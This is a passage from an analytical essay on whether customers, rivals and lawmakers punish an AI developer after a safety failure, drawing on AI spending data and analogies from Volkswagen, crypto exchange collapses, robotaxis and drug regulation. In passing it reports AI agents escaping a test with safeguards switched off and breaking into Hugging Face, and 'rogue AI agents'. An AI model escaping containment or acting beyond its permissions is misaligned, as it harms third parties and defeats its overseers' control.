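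Ramp's economist, Kharazian, has consistently attributed these movements to price and product quality. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, he pointed out that Claude Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a month after its release, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens (the small chunks of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic. TechCentral.ie reports that Kharazian also suggested that OpenAI's newest products appealed to programmers and that Fable's strict data storage terms put buyers off. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

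That last explanation suggests that buyers do respond to some risks, at least when their own data is involved. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face but not OpenAI's paying customers. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed even after their own computers were knocked out, so it would have been surprising if many of OpenAI's had left over an attack on another company.

Price cuts may also have hidden some of the reaction, as they did at CrowdStrike. According to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI cut the prices of two cheaper models by up to 80% at the end of July. The article links the timing to the release of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, and OpenAI may well have planned the cuts before the break-in. They still gave customers a reason to stay when some might have been thinking of leaving.

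Nobody can observe what OpenAI's share would have been without the break-in. If the gap had kept widening by 1.4 points a month, as it did in June, it would have reached 8.5 points by October, twice the actual figure. By that estimate, OpenAI did fairly well after its failure. But one month is far too short to establish a trend, and the new models released throughout the period could also have affected the gap.

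Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp acknowledges in its methodology that they may be more likely than other businesses to adopt AI, and TechCentral.ie notes that many are technology firms. Ramp handles only about 1.5% of American business card spending, according to Fortune. Its index excludes consumers, free tools, workers' personal accounts, and big companies that use other payment systems. Technology firms may have been calmer than most because they understood that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and a hospital or school district could have reacted quite differently.

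Marshall's survey reaches some of the larger buyers that Ramp misses. OpenAI came first in August, with 33% of those who named a main agent platform, ahead of Google with 24% and Anthropic with 11%. OpenAI still seemed popular with these buyers. But Anthropic had led in June and Microsoft in July, and the mix of respondents changed each time, so the survey can't show whether OpenAI gained or lost customers.

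### Firms that pay two suppliers

A business can lose confidence in a developer without closing its account. Suppose a firm spends $700 a month with OpenAI and $300 with Anthropic, then moves $600 of its OpenAI spending to Anthropic. OpenAI's share of the firm's spending falls from 70% to 10%, but Ramp's main index doesn't change, because the firm still pays both.

Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2026, 16% of the businesses in Ramp's sample did, twice the share of a year earlier, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The overlap was much larger in October, when 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is about half of all AI buyers and 70% of OpenAI's customers. Some of the increase since January comes from Ramp's change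 of method.

Even firms that seek cheaper alternatives tend to keep their old suppliers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 85.8% of businesses using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models also paid OpenAI in June, and 93.2% also paid Anthropic.

Spending data should better reveal when customers move only some of their work to another developer. In the sample of businesses that let Ramp track their token use, OpenAI's share of spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending 25 September to 35.1% in the week ending 23 October. Its share of tokens fell much less, from 40.2% to 37.2%, while total token use grew by 37%. The businesses used about 27% more of OpenAI's tokens and paid about 14% less for them, which cheaper tokens explain better than lost trust does.

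Weekly totals are noisy. Kharazian found that token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic over October, so OpenAI grew faster over the month even though the weekly totals seem unfavourable to it.

### The customers who matter most

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. In Ramp's sample, that top 1% of AI buyers is about 475 firms. They spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median buyer spent $16.32.

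The number of customers who leave after a failure is a poor measure of how much revenue the developer loses. Imagine a developer with 1,000 business customers, ten of which provide 80% of its revenue. Losing 100 of the small customers would reduce its revenue by only 2%, while losing two of the big ones would reduce it by 16%. The biggest spenders are also fairly similar. Most are venture-backed technology, finance or technical services companies, so one piece of news could easily lead many of them to leave at once.

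Other estimates of this concentration are lower but still high. YipitData, a research firm cited in Wallstreetcn's article, found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Losing either of them after a failure would probably hurt Anthropic more than prolonged bad press.

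Ramp's first August estimate for the top 1% of spenders, covering the month after the break-in, was too low. Fortune (2026) reported that this group had cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% that month. Ramp's first figures showed a fall from $7,976 to $7,205, which Kharazian attributed partly to engineers' summer holidays and lower prices. Ramp raised the August figure to $8,568 as later transactions came in. A forecaster could easily have mistaken the first estimate for a reaction to the break-in.

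### Contracts, limits on agents and insurance

Buyers might keep a supplier but trust it with less, as security consultants have urged. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who said of the AI developers that "we can't necessarily expect them to police themselves" in the way every organisation would want. Kristin Lowery of Optiv, another security firm, called the incidents "a repeatable risk pattern". Both companies sell help with this problem, and their advice doesn't prove that clients followed it. Lowery also said that many organisations have no reliable list of the agents they run, which would make it hard to impose limits.

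Payment records suggest that most businesses were supervising AI closely anyway. Stevens (2026) reasoned in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that unsupervised agents would be as busy at weekends as on weekdays. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Fear of rogue agents could have contributed to the fall, but so could growing use by office workers who take Sundays off. Some companies have also made cheaper models the default for their staff, which reduces use of the most capable models, but they told Ramp they did it to save money.

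Insurers had started to limit their exposure to AI before the break-in. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many American insurers, has offered optional clauses since January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, covering claims that arise from almost any use or development of AI. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion has good reason to supervise its agents closely, because it would have to pay for the damage they cause itself or try to recover the money from the developer, whose contract may well cap what it owes.

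These exclusions are a much weaker reason to change developers, because they apply whichever company made the model. Some insurers distinguish between models. Munich Re has sold cover against poor AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a company that assesses AI models before it insures them. If policies like these became common, a developer with a bad safety record could become more expensive to use, even for customers who didn't know about that record.

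## Whether rivals gain or suffer: exchange collapses and robotaxis

Ramp's payment records show whether businesses stopped paying OpenAI, but not whether its rivals benefited overall. A rival could win some of OpenAI's customers and still be worse off if investors and regulators became warier of every AI developer. Economists usually estimate the overall effect from share prices, because investors try to account for all the consequences.

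### How an event study works

Barnett and King's research on chemical accidents was an event study, which checks whether news moved a firm's shares more than their usual relationship with the stock market would predict. *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion* (Helwege and Zhang, 2014) estimates that relationship from 200 trading days, ending 50 days before the news. The estimate gives *α*, the shares' typical daily return when the market doesn't move, and *β*, the extra return that usually accompanies a 1% rise in the market. If the shares return *R* on the day of the news and the market returns *M*, the abnormal return is *R* − (*α* + *βM*).

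Suppose *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2 for the rivals of a firm that has just failed. If the market falls 1% that day, the rivals' shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3% instead, the abnormal return is −1.8%. Unrelated news moves shares every day, so economists average the abnormal returns from many failures and check whether chance alone could explain the average.

A negative average means the contagion effect outweighed the competitive effect, and a positive one means the reverse. If investors expect a rival to gain $2 billion from new customers and lose $2 billion to new regulation, its share price won't move. Economists therefore compare industries, or kinds of failure, in which one of the effects should be stronger.

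The method also misses whatever investors had already anticipated. *Good and Bad Credit Contagion* (Jorion and Zhang, 2006) tracked the price of insurance against a default by the telephone company WorldCom. The annual price rose from 1.2% of the insured debt in January 2001 to 20.5% by 29 April 2002, before WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July.

Nobody could run a clean event study of share prices after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not publicly traded, and Google and Meta, which were, earn most of their money from advertising. Evidence on whether rivals gain or suffer has to come from other industries.

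### When a bankruptcy helps competitors

The best-known study of this kind, *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992), examined 59 American bankruptcy filings between 1970 and 1989. All were by firms with liabilities above $120 million, since a smaller failure might not matter to a whole industry. On average, a filing reduced the combined value of the bankrupt firm's competitors by 1%.

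Competitors lost more in heavily indebted industries and in those where their shares had usually moved with the bankrupt firm's. They gained in highly concentrated industries with little debt. When only a few firms remain, each can expect a good share of the bankrupt firm's customers and perhaps higher prices, whereas in a crowded industry competition soon removes any extra profit.

Cheng and McDonald (1996) found a similar contrast. Surviving airlines gained when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads lost. Banks seem to reason the same way as shareholders. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid more to borrow in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, but the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

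However, the gain for rivals is less certain than the average loss. Ray (1998), in *Essay I. Intra-Industry Contagion and Competitive Effects Associated With Corporate Liquidation Announcements*, reviews a later study that dropped the $120 million threshold and found no competitive effect, and bigger losses in more concentrated industries. Another study, of firms that closed voluntarily, found that rivals fared better when the closing firm had more monopoly power.

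The effect on rivals also depends on whether the failed firm disappears. Jorion and Zhang studied 272 cases in which a firm sought protection from its creditors while it reorganised, and 22 in which it closed and sold its assets. Rivals suffered in the first group and gained in the second. A reorganised firm may return with lower costs and compete for its old customers, but when a firm closes, rivals can take those customers. The steelmaker Bethlehem Steel, for instance, benefited when its rival LTV closed.

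A frontier developer that has a safety failure will usually survive it, which makes a large gain for its rivals less likely. Reactions may also be milder than after a bankruptcy. Earlier estimates collected in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) show that a failing firm's own shares fall more than 20% on average after a bankruptcy, but 1% or less after a product recall or a data breach. Volkswagen's shares fell much further after its diesel scandal, losing about a third of their value in two trading days.

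### What Volkswagen's fraud did to other German carmakers

In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studies what happened to the US sales of other German carmakers, chiefly BMW and Mercedes-Benz.

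Bachmann and colleagues first used a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in one group with the change in a group that the event should not have affected. If German makers' sales fell from 100 to 90 while other foreign makers' sales rose from 100 to 105, the estimated effect would be a loss of 15 rather than 10. They also used buyers' choices and car prices to estimate how much people valued each car. By this estimate, Americans came to value the other German makers' vehicles $2,057 less on average, which Bachmann and colleagues calculate reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

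That percentage compares actual sales with what the makers would have sold if their reputation had not suffered, which nobody can observe. BMW's American sales fell by about a tenth in 2016, and Mercedes-Benz's hardly changed. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its exact size, especially because BMW and Mercedes also sold diesels, which buyers had a separate reason to avoid.

The result still counts against the expectation that careful firms profit from a careless one. BMW and Mercedes were obvious alternatives for a disappointed Volkswagen buyer, but all three companies sold their cars partly on the reputation of German engineering. Buyers couldn't test a car's emissions themselves, so they relied on that reputation. Their suspicion of other German carmakers had some basis. In 2020 the owner of Mercedes-Benz agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over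 its own diesel emissions.

AI buyers may also judge developers as a group, but different buyers may group them differently. After a failure at OpenAI, a European ministry might lose confidence in American AI and turn to Mistral, while an American bank might blame only OpenAI.

### Mt. Gox

Bitcoin exchanges let people trade the digital currency bitcoin for ordinary money, and often hold both for customers. They fail often. *Economic Analyses of Security Investments on Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2019) cites a study running into 2015 in which 48% of exchanges had closed.

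The first big exchange collapse was that of Mt. Gox, in Tokyo. *Who are the arbitrageurs* (2021) puts its share of all trading at 80–90% until late 2012 and at just under 60% in the summer of 2013. By December 2013 its share had dropped to about 10%, according to Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2018) in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018*, though popular accounts often give it 70% of the world's trade right up to its collapse. Most customers had therefore left before the failure. New Chinese exchanges had opened, US officials had seized money from one of Mt. Gox's accounts, and customers were having trouble withdrawing dollars.

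Mt. Gox stopped all withdrawals on 7 February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy three weeks later. It had lost track of 750,000 of its customers' bitcoins and 100,000 of its own, which MPR News' *Bitcoin exchange MtGox files for bankruptcy* (2014) valued at nearly $480 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange files for bankruptcy in Japan* valued them at about $425 million and noted that regulators were paying new attention to the currency. The company later found about 200,000 of the missing coins in an old digital wallet.

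Other exchanges suffered almost at once. On 10 February, Mt. Gox blamed a known weakness in bitcoin that let an attacker change a payment's identifying code and then claim the payment had never arrived. *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox* (2014) found that other attackers then began copying the method, and suggests that the announcement may have harmed businesses that had no time to prepare. Bitstamp, a rival exchange, suspended withdrawals for several days. AI developers should recognise this risk, since a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test could help someone exploit the same gap elsewhere.

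The price of bitcoin fell from $1,132 in December 2013 to $172 in January 2015, which hurt every exchange. Mt. Gox was only partly to blame, because the fall began when China barred its banks from dealing in bitcoin.

One and two years after the collapse, the largest exchanges by reported volume were Chinese, led by Huobi and OKCoin. Gerlach and colleagues give the Chinese exchanges more than 90% of trading when Mt. Gox closed. But these exchanges charged no trading fees, so customers could trade with themselves at no charge, and one estimate is that the exchanges overstated volume by up to forty times. In that extreme case, dividing Chinese volume by forty and leaving the rest unchanged would reduce a 90% share to about 18%. A forecaster who measured concentration from the published figures could have been badly wrong about which exchanges had gained.

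Bitfinex and Bitstamp took the lead among exchanges that traded in dollars. Thieves stole about $70 million from Bitfinex's customers in 2016, but the exchange eventually reimbursed them and remained one of the largest. Customers seem to have cared more about getting their money back than about whether the exchange had kept it safe.

Japan passed a law in 2016 that required exchanges to register, and tightened its rules after another large theft in 2018. By the time FTX collapsed, exchanges in Japan had to keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money within about three months, while most of its other customers waited more than two years.

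### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, which at its height was the third-largest crypto exchange, though it had less than a tenth of the market. FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, the largest exchange, said that Binance would sell its holding of the token.

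Customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days before FTX halted withdrawals. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The judge who later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The bankruptcy's administrators eventually recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, with interest, though crypto prices had risen a great deal by then.

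The damage spread in two ways, which Helwege and Zhang distinguish. Counterparty contagion hits firms that have direct dealings with the failed one. BlockFi, a crypto lender that had lent money to Alameda and relied on credit from FTX, went bankrupt on 28 November. Information contagion hits firms that only look similar to the failed one. Binance had lost little in FTX, yet its customers withdrew about $6 billion over three days in mid-December, as rumours spread about its finances and a possible prosecution. Withdrawals of roughly that size had brought down FTX, but Binance paid its customers and stayed in business.

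Helwege and Zhang found both kinds of contagion in their own sample of American financial firms, though neither was exceptionally large. Information contagion was stronger when a firm first got into serious trouble than when it went bankrupt, which fits the speed of the run on FTX's rivals.

Binance appeared to gain at first. The data firm CCData put its share of spot trading (immediate purchases and sales) at about half before the collapse and 57% in February 2023. Its share was down to roughly 30% a year after the collapse and slightly lower after two years. Binance's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, rose from about 2,500 points to 3,250 and then fell to 900. Its share therefore suggested consolidation after three months and the opposite after a year.

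Binance's retreat had its own causes. It stopped charging fees on most bitcoin trades in mid-2022, which inflated its volume, and brought them back in March 2023. US regulators sued it that month and again in June. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and Zhao resigned. Much of the lost business went to Bybit and other overseas exchanges rather than to the most closely regulated firms. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, cut about a fifth of its staff in January 2023 and partly blamed the fallout from FTX. It did well later, when most of the new American bitcoin funds chose it to hold their coins.

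Much of the regulation that followed FTX's collapse was already on the way. The European Commission had proposed the EU's law on crypto-assets in 2020, and negotiators agreed on its main terms four months before FTX failed. The law took effect for exchanges at the end of 2024. American prosecutors had been investigating Binance since 2018. Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, but that law covers stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, and would not have stopped FTX from taking its customers' money. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill on exchanges the same month, nearly three years after the collapse.

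### Proofs of reserves

Within weeks of FTX's failure, Binance, OKX, Crypto.com and other exchanges published "proofs of reserves" without waiting for legislators to act. These were meant to show that the exchanges held the coins they owed.

An exchange first shows that it controls certain wallets, whose contents anyone can look up. It then turns each customer's balance into a short code and repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one remains. Each customer can check that their own balance went into the final code without seeing anyone else's. The exchange passes if the wallets hold at least the total of all customer balances.

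The test leaves out other debts. Suppose an exchange holds $110 million in coins and owes its customers $100 million, and so reports reserves of 110%. If it has also borrowed $30 million from lenders, it owes $20 million more than it holds. An exchange could also borrow coins just for the day of the test. In March 2023 the US body that oversees auditors warned investors that such reports were "inherently limited".

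Specialists had known for years that exchanges should also prove what they owe. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) describes a scheme called Provisions, in which exchanges would regularly show that they could settle every account without revealing customers' details. Kraken, Bitstamp and a few other exchanges had published simpler proofs after Mt. Gox failed, but most stopped as memories of the failure faded.

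The second attempt lasted longer, despite a bad start. Mazars, the accounting firm that had checked Binance's bitcoin, stopped this work for all its crypto clients in December 2022, about a week after reporting on Binance. The exchanges continued without it, and Binance and OKX were still publishing monthly proofs in 2025. By then the practice had become useful to the exchanges. When hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit that February, customers rushed to withdraw, and within days Bybit published a new proof showing that it had replaced the missing coins.

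Monthly proofs of reserves are a real safety norm, but they are easy for a solvent exchange to publish and they reassure its customers. An AI developer's incident reports are harder to publish and worry customers, because they appear only when something has gone wrong. A closer equivalent would be a regular statement of how much agent activity the developer had monitored, which it could publish in good months as well as bad. Developers would probably keep publishing these statements for longer than incident reports, but the statements could have the same weakness as proofs of reserves if developers chose what to leave out.

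### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are AI systems that can injure people, and few companies operate them. In August 2023 California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo shares a parent company with Google.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

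More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video in these meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and the company's misleading account.

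Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later it admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited the time and money needed to grow the business and increasing competition. The collision began the decline, but Cruise had also been losing money heavily, and a richer or more patient owner might have kept it going.

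Waymo suffered very little from Cruise's collision. A crowd burned one of Waymo's cars in San Francisco in February 2024, and state officials briefly held up its plan to expand, but they approved it on 1 March, less than five months after the collision. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 250,000 the following April.

Not all of that growth came from Cruise's failure. Waymo had been operating in Phoenix for years and had the money to expand anyway. But Cruise had been its only large American competitor, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox did not open rival services to the public until 2025.

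Three things helped Waymo. Cruise's cover-up gave officials a reason to punish Cruise that did not apply to anyone else. The state could remove one company from the road with a single order. American companies must report robotaxi crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders could compare the two companies' records instead of judging driverless cars as a group.

Waymo's success has since made it the company whose failures matter most. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, from November 2026, reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two recalls, one of them without a fix, according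 to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Waymo nevertheless kept providing more than half a million rides a week. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California had taken Cruise off the road altogether but restricted only part of Waymo's service, probably mostly because the two cases differed in the harm done and in how candid the companies were. But regulators may also find it harder to punish a firm after its competitors have gone. Suspending Cruise left San Francisco with another robotaxi company, whereas by 2026 a full suspension of Waymo would have removed most of the service.

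### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

In Lang and Stulz's results, concentration favours rivals only when the industry also has little debt. Frontier AI is concentrated, and the labs raise much of their money from investors, but they have also promised to buy computing power for years ahead, and those promises work rather like debt. A fall in confidence across the industry could leave several developers unable to pay for the computing power they had ordered. The damage could also spread to the cloud companies that supply them and in some cases own part of them. Rivals' experience would then be closer to BlockFi's failure than to Waymo's gains.

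Governments have some power to remove an AI developer from the market, but less than California had over Cruise. Buyers did not move to Anthropic's main rival when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for part of June 2026. OpenAI's share of the businesses in Ramp's index did not change that month, and Anthropic's rose. But the order left Anthropic's other models available, while Cruise's customers had no older Cruise car to fall back on.

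The biggest difference from robotaxis is that AI developers' safety records can't be properly compared. Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven alongside its crash figures, but OpenAI's list of 19 incidents doesn't include a comparable measure of use. If one developer reported 19 incidents in a billion agent tasks and another reported four in 100 million, the second would have about twice the rate despite the shorter list. Until developers publish comparable figures, a careful one will struggle to prove that it deserves the customers a careless one has lost. Buyers are likely to distrust it too, as Americans did BMW after Volkswagen's emissions scandal, rather than judge it separately, as California did Waymo when it suspended Cruise's permits.

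## Whether law follows and whom it favours: drug disasters

California could suspend Cruise's permits about three weeks after the collision because state law already required driverless cars to have them. Where no such power exists, legislators have to create it after the failure, and they often don't. American drug law is the best-studied case in which they did. On three occasions, after a drug had harmed people, Congress gave new powers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell. Economists still disagree about which companies gained from these changes.

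### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 act

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs effective against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. According to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the company had checked only how the product looked, tasted and smelled, although a test on animals or a search of published research would have revealed the danger.

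*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that selling a poisonous drug was not illegal. The FDA recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made, but its only legal ground for doing so was that the word "elixir" on the label implied the product contained alcohol.

A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been before the Senate since 12 June 1933. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, thought some law was always likely to pass and that the fight was over how much opponents could remove first. Apple growers objected to limits on pesticide residues, and newspapers that earned money from drug advertisements barely mentioned the bill. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

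The final version of the bill added a requirement that companies show the FDA a new drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had not proposed a licensing system in 1933, and Cavers considered one politically impossible. He admits that their original bill might not have prevented the elixir deaths. The disaster therefore changed what the law required as well as speeding its passage.

The reformers did not get everything they wanted. In the months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, although the reformers wanted the FDA to have it. Most false advertisers would face at most an order to stop.

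### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It left around 10,000 children with severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it in November 1961. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data, although she did not yet know about the birth defects.

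Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, mainly to lower drug prices. By the summer of 1962 the bill was failing. Then Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, according to the magazine Asterisk, and the paper published it on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the amendments 87 days later.

Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. From 1962 the FDA had to approve each new drug first, and the company had to prove that it was both safe and effective. *New Rules for New Drugs* observes that nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. The requirement to prove effectiveness was already in the pending bill, and the disaster led Congress to pass it. But Congress dropped Kefauver's plan to make drug companies license their patents to competitors, the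 part of the bill most likely to hurt large firms.

### Vioxx and the 2007 amendments

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and several colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

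In 1998, three doctors proposed an independent drug safety board in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and in 2005 Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd introduced a bill for a separate safety centre inside the FDA. Congress created neither, but on 27 September 2007 President Bush signed a law that let the FDA order studies of drugs already on sale, require new warnings and restrict how doctors used risky drugs.

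The FDA's budget had a lot to do with the timing. Since 1992, drug companies had paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the FDA had worked to deadlines, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes. The law authorising the fees was due to expire at the end of September 2007. Unless Congress renewed it, the FDA would lose much of the money that paid its reviewers, so supporters of stricter safety rules attached them to the renewal.

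| Disaster | Earlier proposal | Harm became widely known in the US | Law signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Senate bill, June 1933 | October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Senate bill, April 1961 | July 1962 | October 1962 | 3 months |
| Vioxx | Doctors' proposal, 1998 | September 2004 | September 2007 | 3 years |

The number of victims does not determine how quickly Congress legislates after a drug disaster. Congress took longest over the drug that probably hurt the most Americans. It acted fastest over thalidomide, although only about 17 babies in the United States are known to have been born with injuries from the drug, which its would-be American seller had given to doctors as samples.

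### When a disaster produces a law

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda and gives existing proposals a chance of being adopted. John Kingdon, who coined the term in 1984, thought that policy changes when people have noticed a problem, someone has already worked out a solution, and politicians have a reason to act.

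Thomas Birkland later made the idea easier to test by defining a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of harm to come), affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will attract. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021), such events are more powerful when the harm is severe or widespread and seems to come without warning. Their power also depends on how people explain the cause, which narrows the range of solutions, and on the agencies and laws already in place.

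Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare add another factor, the number of people who speak up about the issue, and use it to explain why earthquakes and hurricanes have different political effects. Scientists and engineers who want safer buildings have long been organised around earthquakes, and they use each one to argue for prevention. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and discussion in Congress after a hurricane tended to stay on disaster relief.

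An organised group seems to have mattered in 1938 too. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) examines the act as a case of the "tragedy narrative", in which a shocking event angers the public and politicians respond by regulating. According to Asterisk's summary, Carpenter's later history of the FDA gives the agency and its allies most of the credit. Newspapers gave the elixir deaths limited coverage, partly because most of the victims were Black men. Sympathy grew after a report, written with help from government officials, drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

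The deaths probably mainly influenced legislators and the women's organisations that were already campaigning. FDA historians still say that a public outcry pushed the bill through, but Cavers, writing within months of its passage, describes a public that knew almost nothing about it. The *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

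Many disasters produce no law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Nachlis, in *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, traces repeated and mostly unsuccessful attempts from the 1940s onwards to restrict popular psychiatric drugs already on sale. Nachlis takes this as evidence that doctors kept considerable independence, even from an agency as strong as the FDA.

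Regulation can even become weaker after a disaster. In 1989 contaminated supplements of L-tryptophan, an amino acid people took to help them sleep, made about 1,500 Americans ill and killed more than 30. The FDA proposed tighter control of supplements, but this time its opponents were better organised. Manufacturers and their customers campaigned against the proposal, and in 1994 Congress passed a law that instead limited the agency's power over supplements.

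A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the three drug laws as evidence that disasters reliably lead to legislation. The disasters behind them are famous because a law followed, and disasters that produced no law are much easier to forget.

### Who gained from the 1962 rules

In the 1930s, Cavers found a little support for stricter drug rules among companies with better products. These firms stood to gain from rules that drove out quacks, but their fear of the burden was stronger. The 1962 amendments are a better test of who benefits, because they made every new drug more expensive to develop.

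The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the market, and checked that it fitted the years before 1962. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) reports that the model predicted 41 new drugs a year for the years after 1962. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, about 60% fewer than the model predicted.

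Fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a new drug that didn't work, so if the 1962 amendments were keeping bad drugs out, demand for new drugs should have held up better after that year, but it hardly did. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports Peltzman's conclusion that the amendments cost the public a net $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death.

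Critics have attacked both parts of this argument. Introductions of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and were already falling when the law passed, and the FDA argued that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. Companies might also have become more careful after thalidomide whatever Congress did. Peltzman relied on doctors to notice useless drugs, which is difficult when many patients recover anyway. The FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, using expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences, and judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. If about 30% of the older drugs didn't work, some of the fall in new ones was surely a benefit.

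A comparison with Britain addresses the worry that there were simply fewer new drugs left to discover, because British companies faced the same chemistry under looser rules. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The ratio suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug and that something else caused the rest of the decline. This supports a smaller version of Peltzman's claim, though the comparison may understate the effect of regulation because Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide.

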